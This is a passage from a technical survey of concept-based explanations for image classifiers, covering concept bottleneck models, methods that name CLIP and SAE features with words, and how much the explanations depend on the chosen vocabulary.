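Here $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$, and $b_F$ contains one constant per class. The penalty in its usual form combines the sum of the squared weights with the sum of their absolute values, though the paper omits the square. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the absolute-value term dominates. It pushes a weight toward zero equally strongly however small the weight becomes, so a weight that barely improves the predictions ends at exactly zero.

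The constant $\lambda$ controls how many weights are nonzero. Oikarinen and colleagues adjusted it for each dataset until classes averaged 25 to 35 nonzero weights. In the ImageNet model, 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights were nonzero, or less than 1%.

### Accuracy on five datasets

The fairest comparison is with a "sparse standard" model, which applies the same kind of sparse layer to the backbone's features without any words in between. The last row shows label-free models without the sparsity penalty.

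| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.80% | 70.10% | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| Sparse standard | 82.96% | 58.34% | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Label-free | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| Label-free, dense | 87.50% | 67.93% | 74.25% | 48.25% | 74.09% |

On ImageNet, the label-free model is 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. Sparsity alone accounts for 1.8 points of that gap, and basing the decision on words accounts for the other 2.4. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, however, the label-free model is more accurate than the sparse standard network.

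The likely reason is the choice of backbone. For ImageNet and CUB, the backbone had already learned to distinguish exactly those classes, so a few of its features suffice for each class. For the CIFAR datasets, the backbone was CLIP's image encoder, and for Places365 it was a network trained on ImageNet. The features of these two backbones suit other tasks, and the concept layer combines them into directions that GPT-3 has linked to the new classes.

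Differences in backbone also limit comparisons between papers. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reran the label-free method with two backbones, using about 27 concepts per class, and got 66.03% accuracy on ImageNet with one and 79.70% with the other.

### Reading a decision

After training the concept layer, the method rescales each concept's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The contribution of concept $j$ to class $i$ for an image $x$ is the weight times the activation:

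$$\mathrm{contribution} = W_{F[i,j]} \; f_c(x)_j$$

These contributions and the constant for the class add up exactly to the class's score. When the model classified a photo as a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head". The absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the score, because that concept had a negative activation and a negative weight, and their product is positive. Charts of the decision show it as "NOT a rosy breast".

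The weights also describe the model as a whole. In the ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" supports both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colors favor "orange", and yellow colors and limes favor "lemon". A user can also correct a single decision by changing a concept's activation. The model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because the activation of "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that activation to 0 produced the right answer.

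A short list of top concepts is still an incomplete explanation. In the sparse models, the five largest contributions often account for 60% to 70% of the decision, compared with a few percent in the dense versions. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee this level of sparsity. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) reused the three GPT-3 prompts and the same text cutoffs to classify photos of people by activity. For one photo of someone frying food, 332 concepts had nonzero contributions. The largest came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but keeping only the top 25 changed the prediction from "frying" to "cooking".

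### Editing the weights by hand

Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the ImageNet model's mistakes into four types: a wrong or ambiguous class label in the dataset, a needed concept missing from the list, a wrong concept activation, and a wrong weight in the final layer. They concentrated on the last type. Setting an activation by hand, as with the strainer, corrects the prediction for only one image, whereas changing a weight in the final layer applies to every image.

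One image showed a hamper that the model had called a shopping basket. Its most active concepts included "a basket", "made of rope or string" and "a fishing net". Hampers are more often woven, so the researchers chose "made of rope or string". They raised its weight for "hamper" by $\Delta w$ and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount. Together the two changes shift the gap between the classes by $2\,\Delta w$ times the concept's activation. If the wrong class leads by $\Delta a$ and the correct one should end up ahead by a margin $b$, then

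$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2 f_c(x)_j}$$

For example, with a lead of 1.0, a margin of 0.5 and an activation of 3, each weight changes by 0.25.

Five edits of this kind changed ten weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Measured against the 500 validation images of the ten affected classes, the net gain of 21 images is 4.2 points. But the evidence is thin, because the overall gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.05 points. The researchers also reported only edits that helped, and measured them on the same validation set that they recommend for checking edits.

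Edits can achieve much more when the training data has a clear flaw. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, created nine such cases. In one, every training photo of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photos didn't. Thirty machine learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those that seemed out of place, taking 34 seconds per case on average. Accuracy on the affected classes rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining reached 82.4%, but it requires photos like those in the test.

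### Post-hoc bottlenecks and LaBo

The post-hoc model in that study came before the label-free one and doesn't train a concept layer against CLIP's scores. It needs only one vector $c_i$ per concept, and the concept's score is the projection of the backbone's features onto that vector:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert_2^2}$$

The concept's vector can come from a linear classifier trained to separate images with the concept from images without it, as in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, here using 50 pairs of images per concept. This works in fields where CLIP performs poorly. With eight dermatological concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", a post-hoc model separated benign from malignant skin lesions almost as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963, where 1 is perfect).

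The vector can also be CLIP's embedding of the word, which requires no example images. The backbone must then be CLIP's own image encoder, because a text embedding has no meaning in another network's feature space. The label-free method removes this restriction by learning $W_c$. For the version with text embeddings, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers". Word lists generated by GPT-3 later gave slightly higher accuracy than ConceptNet's on most datasets.

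On CIFAR-100, the version with CLIP words reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original model. To close the gap, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second path that predicts the class directly from the backbone's features. This raised accuracy to 69.1%, but part of each decision then doesn't use the words.

LaBo, the method in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), also uses CLIP directly, but puts far more effort into the list. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model splits them into shorter phrases. From these candidates $S_y$ for class $y$, LaBo selects a set $C_y$, normally of 50 phrases, that scores highly on

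$$F(C_y) = \beta_1 \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta_2 \sum_{c_1 \in S_y} \max_{c_2 \in C_y} \cos(T_{c_1}, T_{c_2})$$

$D(c)$ is high when CLIP associates the phrase with only a few classes. The second sum is high when every candidate has a close match among the selected phrases, which discourages near-duplicates. At each step, the search adds the phrase that raises $F$ most. For ImageNet this gives about 50,000 phrases, over ten times as many as the label-free model has.

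LaBo then feeds CLIP's scores directly into a linear layer. The weight between a phrase and a class starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class, which helps most when training images are scarce. Across 11 datasets with one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% accuracy, compared with 51.69% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP features. With all the training data, the ordinary classifier averaged 87.38% and LaBo 85.72%.

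### Newer lists and models without CLIP

Later designs change different parts of this pipeline. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write the list for a classifier of illustrated news articles, but still scores the images with CLIP. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) changes the structure of the list. A language model describes each class, summarizes the descriptions into shared attributes such as color and shape, and fills in any that are missing. Each class then depends only on its own descriptions, so "jungle" can't become evidence for "tiger" just because the two often appear together.

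Other designs use an object detector in place of CLIP. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes an earlier method, VLG-CBM, in which a detector that accepts free text marks each concept as present or absent. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does the same with the detector OWLv2. A detector has to locate the concept in the image, whereas CLIP scores the image as a whole.

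Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, use neither CLIP nor a detector. They train a small network to map a classifier's features into the embedding space of an ordinary text encoder. The training uses only the class names and asks the mapped features to reproduce the classifier's own predictions. Afterwards, the model can compare an image with any word, and the vocabulary is the 20,000 most common English words, minus those too close to the class names. If $\tilde f$ is the mapped image and the rows of $C$ and $U$ are the embeddings of the words and class names, the class scores are

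$$S = (\tilde f\, C^{\top})(C\, U^{\top})$$

The first bracket measures how well each word fits the image, and the second measures how close each word is to each class name. Neither requires further training. But the mapping was learned from class names alone, so a high score for "whiskers" may mean only that the image looks like a cat and the text encoder places "whiskers" near "cat".

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, get their concepts from the backbone rather than from a list written in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder on the backbone and show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate each latent and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for the concept, then marks whether it is present in up to 1,000 images. They train a new concept layer on these annotations because the name is only a guess about what the latent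 represents.

De Santis and colleagues compare methods by the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class. When that number was five, their model reached 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-free model reached 62.20%, compared with 76.15% for the original network. This suggests that GPT-3's list misses some of what the backbone uses, although the two models also annotate images differently. Naming and annotation cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

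*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept scores with text. The multimodal model Qwen3-VL writes several captions for each image, a program deletes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the remaining text. The method reached 73.90% accuracy on ImageNet. The phrases that matter most to the classifier become its concepts, so nobody has to choose a vocabulary. However, the method can't be attached to an existing network, so it can explain only its own decisions.

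## How are unnamed directions and latents matched to words?

CLIP-Dissect identifies a neuron by its activations on a set of probe images. Directions and latents are vectors, as are CLIP's word embeddings, so one can compare them directly without images. This only makes sense if both vectors lie in the same space. Vectors found in CLIP's own image embeddings roughly meet that condition. A unit from any other network must first be represented in CLIP's space, either through a learned map or through the images that activate it.

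### Naming a latent by its decoder vector

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image features before choosing any words. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, each image has 1,024 features, and the SAE has 8,192 latents. Training used images from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, but no captions or labels.

Each latent $c$ has a decoder vector $p_c$, the vector that the SAE adds to its output when that latent is active. If the latent stands for a concept, its decoder vector should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP would expect in the caption. The name is therefore the word $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ whose embedding $T(v)$ has the highest cosine similarity to it:

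$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; \cos\bigl(p_c,\, T(v)\bigr)$$

The vocabulary is again the 20,000 most common English words.

To test the names, Rao and colleagues ran an internal survey with 22 responses. It covered 15 latents and, for comparison, 9 of CLIP's own output neurons with labels from CLIP-Dissect. For each unit, participants saw the 12 images from three datasets that activated it most. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept and whether the word described it. The latents generally scored higher on both questions. Latents whose decoder vectors were far from every word tended to have less consistent images. The sample is very small, though, and the neurons' labels came from a different method, so the difference in name ratings could reflect the units, the naming method or both.

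Rao and colleagues got a less favorable result in a second test, which used the 102 attributes of an annotated scene dataset as the vocabulary and the named latents to predict each image's attributes. They scored the predictions by dividing the number of correct attributes by the number that were predicted, annotated or both. The latents scored 18.3%, compared with 22.0% for plain CLIP, which matched the images to the attribute words directly.

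The latents also serve as a concept bottleneck, with a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from their activations. The same 8,192 latents work for every dataset. These are the accuracies with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone:

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
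| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Label-free | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |

On ImageNet and Places365, the model is almost as accurate as the linear classifier. This accuracy isn't evidence that the names are correct, because the predictions would stay the same if every name were replaced with a random word. In a label-free model, by contrast, each word is a training target, so changing the word changes the neuron.

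An experiment with bird photos does depend on the names. In the training photos, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, while the test photos also showed the opposite combinations. The classifier used five latents per class, which for landbirds were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". Keeping only the latents named after birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing only those latents lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The researchers chose which latents to keep by name, so at least these few names partly describe what the latents do.

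### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, but the two kinds of embedding still occupy different regions of the space. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues measured this on MSCOCO photos and captions in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). Cosine similarity averaged about 0.3 between two photos or between two captions, but about 0 between a photo and a caption.

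An invented example with three coordinates gives similar numbers:

| | Shared by images | Shared by texts | Dog or cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The two photos have a cosine similarity of 0.28. The dog photo has a similarity of 0.36 to "dog" and −0.36 to "cat", so choosing the closest word still works. But no weighted sum of the two words can reproduce the photo's embedding, because every such sum has 0 in the first coordinate, where the photo has 0.8. If the weights can't be negative, the best match is "dog" alone, with a similarity of only 0.36.

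Bhalla and colleagues correct for the gap by subtracting the average image embedding from each image's embedding and the average word embedding from each word's, then rescaling each result to length 1. In the example, this removes the first two coordinates, and the dog photo and "dog" become identical. After the correction, the average similarity on MSCOCO was zero within and between the two groups. To check that nothing important was lost, they looked for words that describe the average image and found some that fit photos in general, such as "flickr" and "posed".

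Researchers first attributed the gap to how the encoders are initialized. Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, favor a newer explanation based on information imbalance, in which a photo contains far more than its caption mentions and this leads the training objective to push the embeddings apart. If this is right, subtracting an average can only partly close the gap, because captions omit different details for different images.

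### Writing an image as a sum of words

SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla and colleagues built on this correction, explains a single image embedding. Let $z$ be the corrected embedding and let the columns of $C$ be the corrected embeddings of the words. SpLiCE looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate sum, and the second pushes most weights to exactly zero. In the main experiments, 5 to 20 words per image had weights above zero. The vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen because they appear often in the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many versions of CLIP.

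The weights can't be negative because the opposite of a word's vector has no clear meaning. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 pairs of antonyms and found that their similarity averaged 0.14 after the correction, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. The similarity between a word and the same word with "not" in front averaged 0.61.

The main test rebuilds an embedding from each weighted sum and uses it in place of the original for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class name closest to the image. With 20 to 35 words per image, the rebuilt embeddings kept most of the original accuracy. They scored 66% on the scene dataset SUN397 (compared with 67% for the original embeddings), 86% on the object dataset Caltech101 (compared with 90%), and 83% on VOC2007 (compared with 92%).

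The rebuilt embeddings were still poor copies of the originals, often no closer by cosine similarity than embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly "non-semantic" noise, such as lighting or camera position. It could also include concepts that the vocabulary lacks, and a low reconstruction score isn't enough to tell which is missing. Their ImageNet results suggest that some concepts were. Many ImageNet classes are animals with long names, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

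In at least one case, the words carry the information they name. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on photos of faces lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. But the weighted sum of words describes CLIP's embedding, which can differ from what the image shows. For ImageNet's photos of kimonos, "doll" was among the seven most heavily weighted words, although all the photos showed real people.

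*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with the learned one in Discover-then-Name. SpLiCE takes its features from the vocabulary, so it cannot find a feature that has no entry there.

### Mapping another network into CLIP's space

Both methods so far explain CLIP. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended the comparison to networks that had never been trained on text. They ran ImageNet's training images through such a network $f_s$ and through CLIP's image encoder $f_t$, then fitted a linear map plus a constant from one set of features to the other:

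$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \bigl\lVert W^{\top} f_s(x) + b - f_t(x) \bigr\rVert_2^2$$

The mapping is fitted by ordinary least-squares regression, and using about a fifth of the ImageNet images gave roughly the same result as using all of them. One can then compare any image's mapped features with any word by cosine similarity, and new words require no further training.

Restricting the map to be linear matters because a large network could learn to recognize concepts by itself, and a match with "striped" would then be little evidence about $f_s$. A linear map can only reweight the features $f_s$ already has. It can still mislead, because regression uses whatever predicts CLIP's features. If $f_s$ responds to beaches but not to palm trees, the map may use its beach features to predict the part of CLIP's embedding that reflects palm trees.

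Moayeri and colleagues tested the map with zero-shot classification. On a task with 17 groups of animals, such as salamanders and turtles, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. Most networks did barely better than chance at naming digits, which matter little for understanding ImageNet photos. This failure is reassuring because it indicates that CLIP's word embeddings alone can't produce a high score. On patches of plain color, most of the networks did better than CLIP.

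They also built a bottleneck for a ten-class problem with 28 annotated attributes, and computed the attribute scores by comparing mapped ResNet-50 features with the attributes' names. A linear layer on these scores reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% obtained from the human annotations. The scores were less accurate at detecting individual attributes. An image with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time on average. The scores were most accurate for names of parts and least accurate for colors.

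The training objective affects which words the map can handle. As an alternative, Moayeri and colleagues trained the map to classify ImageNet images using the embeddings of the class names. This improved zero-shot accuracy by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet but reduced it by about 11 points on unrelated ones, because the objective only required the map to preserve information that separated the classes. Sammani and colleagues' 2025 CLIP-free bottleneck also learns its map from class names, so it may have the same weakness. Researchers have since fitted linear maps to the latent states of agents too, where the information a map loses can matter more.

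The map also works for directions. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector per class, which is a direction in feature space. Moayeri and colleagues mapped these vectors into CLIP's space and had the language model GPT-2, guided by CLIP, write one word for each, so the procedure needs no fixed vocabulary. Paid annotators judged the word relevant to images of the class in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the network, though a word can be relevant without being correct.

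### Searching neurons through their top images

SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, needs no map between the two networks. It takes the images that activate neuron $k$ most, about 30 of them, and crops each to the region that matters to the neuron. A CLIP-like model $F$ embeds the crops $E_k$, and their average represents the neuron:

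$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

A neuron's label is the word whose embedding is most similar to $\vartheta_k$, but the neuron gets no label if that similarity is too low. If the image embeddings have length 1, this ranks the words by their average CLIP score on the crops. Ahn and colleagues' WWW ranks words in much the same way, so the labeling itself is not new.

Storing one vector per neuron makes it possible to search in the other direction, from a word to the neurons. For a query $t$, SemanticLens returns the neuron with the highest value of

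$$\cos\bigl(T(t), \vartheta_k\bigr) - \cos\bigl(T(\varnothing), \vartheta_k\bigr)$$

where $T(\varnothing)$ is the embedding of an empty text. The subtraction lowers the rank of neurons whose images resemble any text at all. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" turned up one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

Dreyer and colleagues used the same scores to audit how this network recognizes the class "ox". They wrote one list of valid concepts, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and another of spurious ones, such as "palm tree" and "cart". For each list, they scored a neuron by taking its highest similarity to any concept on the list and subtracting its similarity to the empty text. They used a separate method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the prediction "ox". The scores and estimates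 together sort the important neurons into those that match a valid concept, a spurious one, both or neither.

The network recognized oxen using neurons for horns and short, rough fur, but also neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many ImageNet photos of oxen show farmers at work, so the last three are correlated with the class in the data. The labels correctly describe a spurious correlation that the network relies on, so they are not themselves spurious in the sense used here.

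To test whether these neurons affected the network's decisions, Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained the spurious features but no ox. When the generated images had only one of the three features, real ox photos scored higher than them for "ox" more than 98% of the time. With all three features, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the generated images. The background thus contributes to the decision, although real ox photos still usually score higher.

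This result required inspecting images as well as using a vocabulary, because some of the important neurons at first matched no word better than the empty text. In the images that activated these neurons most, the researchers found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which they added to the spurious list. A neuron can also lack a match for reasons other than a missing concept. Many neurons in VGG-16, an older network, matched nothing because they responded to several unrelated things.

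Dreyer and colleagues repeated the audit for 26 more classes, and each had at least one important neuron that matched no valid concept. The network used snow to recognize shovels and children to recognize screwdrivers. These examples are convincing, but the overall count depends on how complete each list of valid concepts was, because a legitimate feature missing from the list also counts as a mismatch.

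### Building the features into CLIP

An SAE approximates an already trained model, usually with some loss of accuracy. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a new CLIP whose own outputs are sparse. They changed the standard procedure by making the final layer of each encoder replace negative values with zero and by giving it 55,296 outputs, 72 times as many as before. Less than 1% of these outputs are active for a typical input, even without a sparsity penalty.

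This largely avoids the problem of matching an image feature to a text embedding. Both encoders write to the same 55,296 features, and the training rewards a matching image and caption for activating the same ones. To name feature $k$, one runs every word through the text encoder and picks the word that activates the feature most:

$$s_k = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; T_k(v)$$

where $T_k(v)$ is feature $k$'s activation for the word $v$. The list has 98,619 words. It combines the 20,000 common words with the first word of every synonym set in WordNet.

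The method works only if a feature responds to both images and words. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on CLIP's joint space produced mostly features that responded to one or the other. In Sparse CLIP, most features responded to both, even after 1% of training. For most features, the top words and images agreed, as with "dog", "cat" and "David Beckham". Others were harder to summarize in one word, such as a feature that responded to British banknotes, buildings and food and had mostly city names as its top words.

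The sparse model averaged 75.6% on six zero-shot classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. It was worse at matching photos with captions, ranking a correct caption first for 59.9% of photos, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary CLIP. The new layer makes the image encoder 14% larger, so the classification gain may not come from sparsity.

To compare interpretability, Qin and colleagues measured the similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, the average cosine similarity was 0.485 for the dataset as a whole, about 0.52 for two existing SAEs, and 0.559 for the sparsest version of their model, Sparse CLIP. This favors Sparse CLIP, but the SAEs came from other projects, and one had been trained on a smaller CLIP.

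Qin and colleagues tested the names more directly with a steering experiment. They connected the sparse image encoder to a language model and asked the model for the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Before it answered, they switched off the features that the correct class name activated most and switched on those for a random other class. The answers shifted away from the correct name and toward the other. Strong changes to more than one or two features often garbled the output.

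Sparse CLIP can't explain an existing CLIP model, because its features belong to a new network. Even in that network, a feature's name applies only to the point in training when it was assigned. The feature finally named "David Beckham" had earlier responded most to "goatee" and then to "Ryan Gosling".

### What the list still controls

Discover-then-Name and Sparse CLIP learn features before matching them to words, so the vocabulary does not determine which features exist. A feature without a good word still has its top images, contributes to predictions, and can get a better name later without retraining. By contrast, in a label-free bottleneck or in SpLiCE, a concept missing from the vocabulary has no feature of its own.

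The choice of features then depends mainly on the training data. Rao and colleagues found few fine-grained concepts, such as the body parts of birds, and attribute this to the size and content of CC3M. Their "plane" latent was also active for a photo of an airport terminal, probably because CLIP associates the two.

The vocabulary still limits what a feature can be called. Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added the longer phrases to the vocabulary, each latent was matched to the right one. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge respectively. Someone who saw only the label "prague" would have no reason to think of arches. Names with a low similarity to their latent tend to be worse, so the similarity gives some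 indication of whether a name is reliable.

Mahajan and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, reversed the order in 2026 by choosing 26 words first. They fixed an SAE's decoder vectors to the embeddings of these words and trained only the encoder. On artificial images of digits with exactly 26 known attribute values, the latents they examined closely tracked their assigned words. Switching off the three latents for stroke thickness reduced accuracy at recognizing thickness to about chance and left the other attributes nearly unaffected. But they call the fixed list a restrictive assumption and dropped it for natural photos, where nobody can list all the attributes in advance.

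A name can fit a latent without fully specifying what the latent responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a latent called "dog" may depend on the whole animal or only on a patch of fur. They shift an image's crop slightly and measure how far the latent's activation moves within the area both crops share. The activations of latents tied to a local texture stay in place, while those of latents that depend on the wider scene tend to move. Two latents with the same name can therefore play different roles in the network.

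Some recent work does not use a predefined word list. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace how features in different layers of a vision transformer influence one another, and interpret each feature by looking at its top images. This avoids having to label a feature with the nearest available word, but someone has to look at the images.

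## How much do the explanations change when the list changes?

Oikarinen and Weng tested how much CLIP-Dissect depends on its vocabulary by running it on the final layer of ResNet-50 with five different lists, using the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images each time. They again used the language model mpnet to measure how close the chosen word was in meaning to each neuron's class name.

| Vocabulary | Average similarity to the class name |
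|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

A longer list of common words gives better labels, but a list's length matters less than its content. Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts, all visible in photos, give labels as good as those from 3,000 common words. The 1,000 class names give far better labels than 20,000 common words.

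The last figure, 0.97, is so high because the list contained the correct names. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 95% of the neurons, and an exact match has a similarity of 1, so these neurons contribute 0.95 to the average. The other 5% must average about 0.49, roughly the same as with the lists of common words. Nobody has a list that is sure to contain the right names for a hidden layer, so the figures for common words are a better guide to how well CLIP-Dissect works there.

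### What an added word does to the old ones

A new word can change a neuron's label even when CLIP-Dissect doesn't choose it. In WPMI, a word's score is the log of its probability on the neuron's top images, minus a penalty for words that are probable across the whole layer. The probabilities for one image add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so a new word takes some probability from all the others. It multiplies the probability of every old word on image $x_i$ by the same factor:

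$$f_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{aP_{i,j}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{aP_{i,j}} + e^{aP_{i,\mathrm{new}}}}$$

The first term of WPMI therefore falls by the same amount for every old word, so it doesn't change their order. But the penalty averages over all the neurons in the layer, and the factors depend on each neuron's images. The penalty falls more for an old word that gets most of its average from neurons whose images also fit the new word.

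In the earlier example, "zebra" fitted the neuron's two images better than "horse" did, but at $\lambda = 1$ the penalty made "horse" the label. Suppose someone adds "stripes" to the list, and half of the layer's many neurons respond to striped animals. The products for "zebra" and "horse" average 0.56 and 0.02 in that half, and 0.04 and 0.18 in the other. The averages over the whole layer are then 0.30 and 0.10, as before.

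Suppose "stripes" takes 50% of the probability on each image in the striped half, 10% on each image in the other half, and 30% on each of the neuron's two images. With two images per neuron, the old products shrink to 25%, 81% and 49% of their previous values, respectively.

| | "zebra" | "horse" | "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product before | 0.342 | 0.170 | – |
| Layer average before | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
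| Product divided by average, before | 1.14 | 1.70 | – |
| Product after | 0.168 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Layer average after | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| Product divided by average, after | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

Adding "stripes" to the list changes the label from "horse" to "zebra", although "stripes" ranks last. On the neuron's own images, "zebra" is still about twice as probable as "horse". Only the penalties have changed, because most of the probability assigned to "stripes" comes from images that had counted against "zebra".

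With SoftWPMI, the default formula, adding a word can reorder the old ones through the first term as well. Each image contributes a factor of $(1 - \pi_i) + \pi_i\, p(t_m \mid x_i)$, and a new word shrinks only the second part, which changes how much the images count relative to one another. In the earlier calculation with 20,000 equally likely words, the top image counted about 15 times as much as the 100th. With 1,000 words, it counts about 9 times as much. The length of the list is therefore an implicit parameter of the method, even if the extra words have nothing to do with the neuron.

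### Bottlenecks from different lists

The choice of list usually doesn't have a large effect on the accuracy of a label-free concept bottleneck model. Oikarinen and colleagues trained models on lists from GPT-3 and from ConceptNet, with the same filters for both. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet, the models trained on GPT-3's lists were 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate.

The exception was the bird dataset CUB, where accuracy was 74.31% with GPT-3's list and 2.19% with ConceptNet's. Random guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%. ConceptNet works well only for fairly common single words, so the researchers split longer class names and looked up each part, such as "great", "white" and "shark" for "great white shark". This gives some useful words for a shark, but it fails for a species such as the groove-billed ani.

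Accuracy can reveal a very bad list, but it doesn't distinguish between two reasonable ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues reran the GPT-3 prompts for ImageNet, they got 4,380 concepts after filtering, compared with 4,523 the first time. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list. But the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" contributed to both models' decisions but by different amounts, and other concepts appeared in only one of the two explanations.

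The published comparison covers only two images, so it isn't clear how often the explanations differ this much. The explanations don't contradict each other, because each describes a different classifier, built from its own list. But a reader who sees only one explanation could easily mistake its words for the features that identify the class, even though another run of the same prompts would have produced different words.

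### Separating the list from the images

With Network Dissection, changing the concept list usually means changing the images too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran it on a scene-classification network, once with ADE20k (about 20,000 images) and once with Pascal (about 10,000), both parts of Broden. Of the 123 neurons that received a label both times, 60 got very different labels. The paper's 2023 supplement gives the number as 69, including milder changes such as "car" to "bus".

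For some neurons, the supplement's scores show whether the list or the images caused the change. Neuron 185 is labeled "chair" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Its overlap (IoU) on the ADE20k images is 0.077 with "chair" and 0.014 with "horse", while on the Pascal images it is 0.011 with "chair" and 0.153 with "horse". Both words were available both times, so the list can't be why the label changed.

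The supplement gives evidence against one possible explanation, that such neurons are polysemantic and respond to both concepts. Only 7 of the 69 neurons pass the threshold for both labels. This count may be too low, because a word that a dataset doesn't use always scores zero. For example, neuron 257 has an overlap of 0.279 with "bus" on Pascal and zero on ADE20k, where the label for buses seems to be "autobus".

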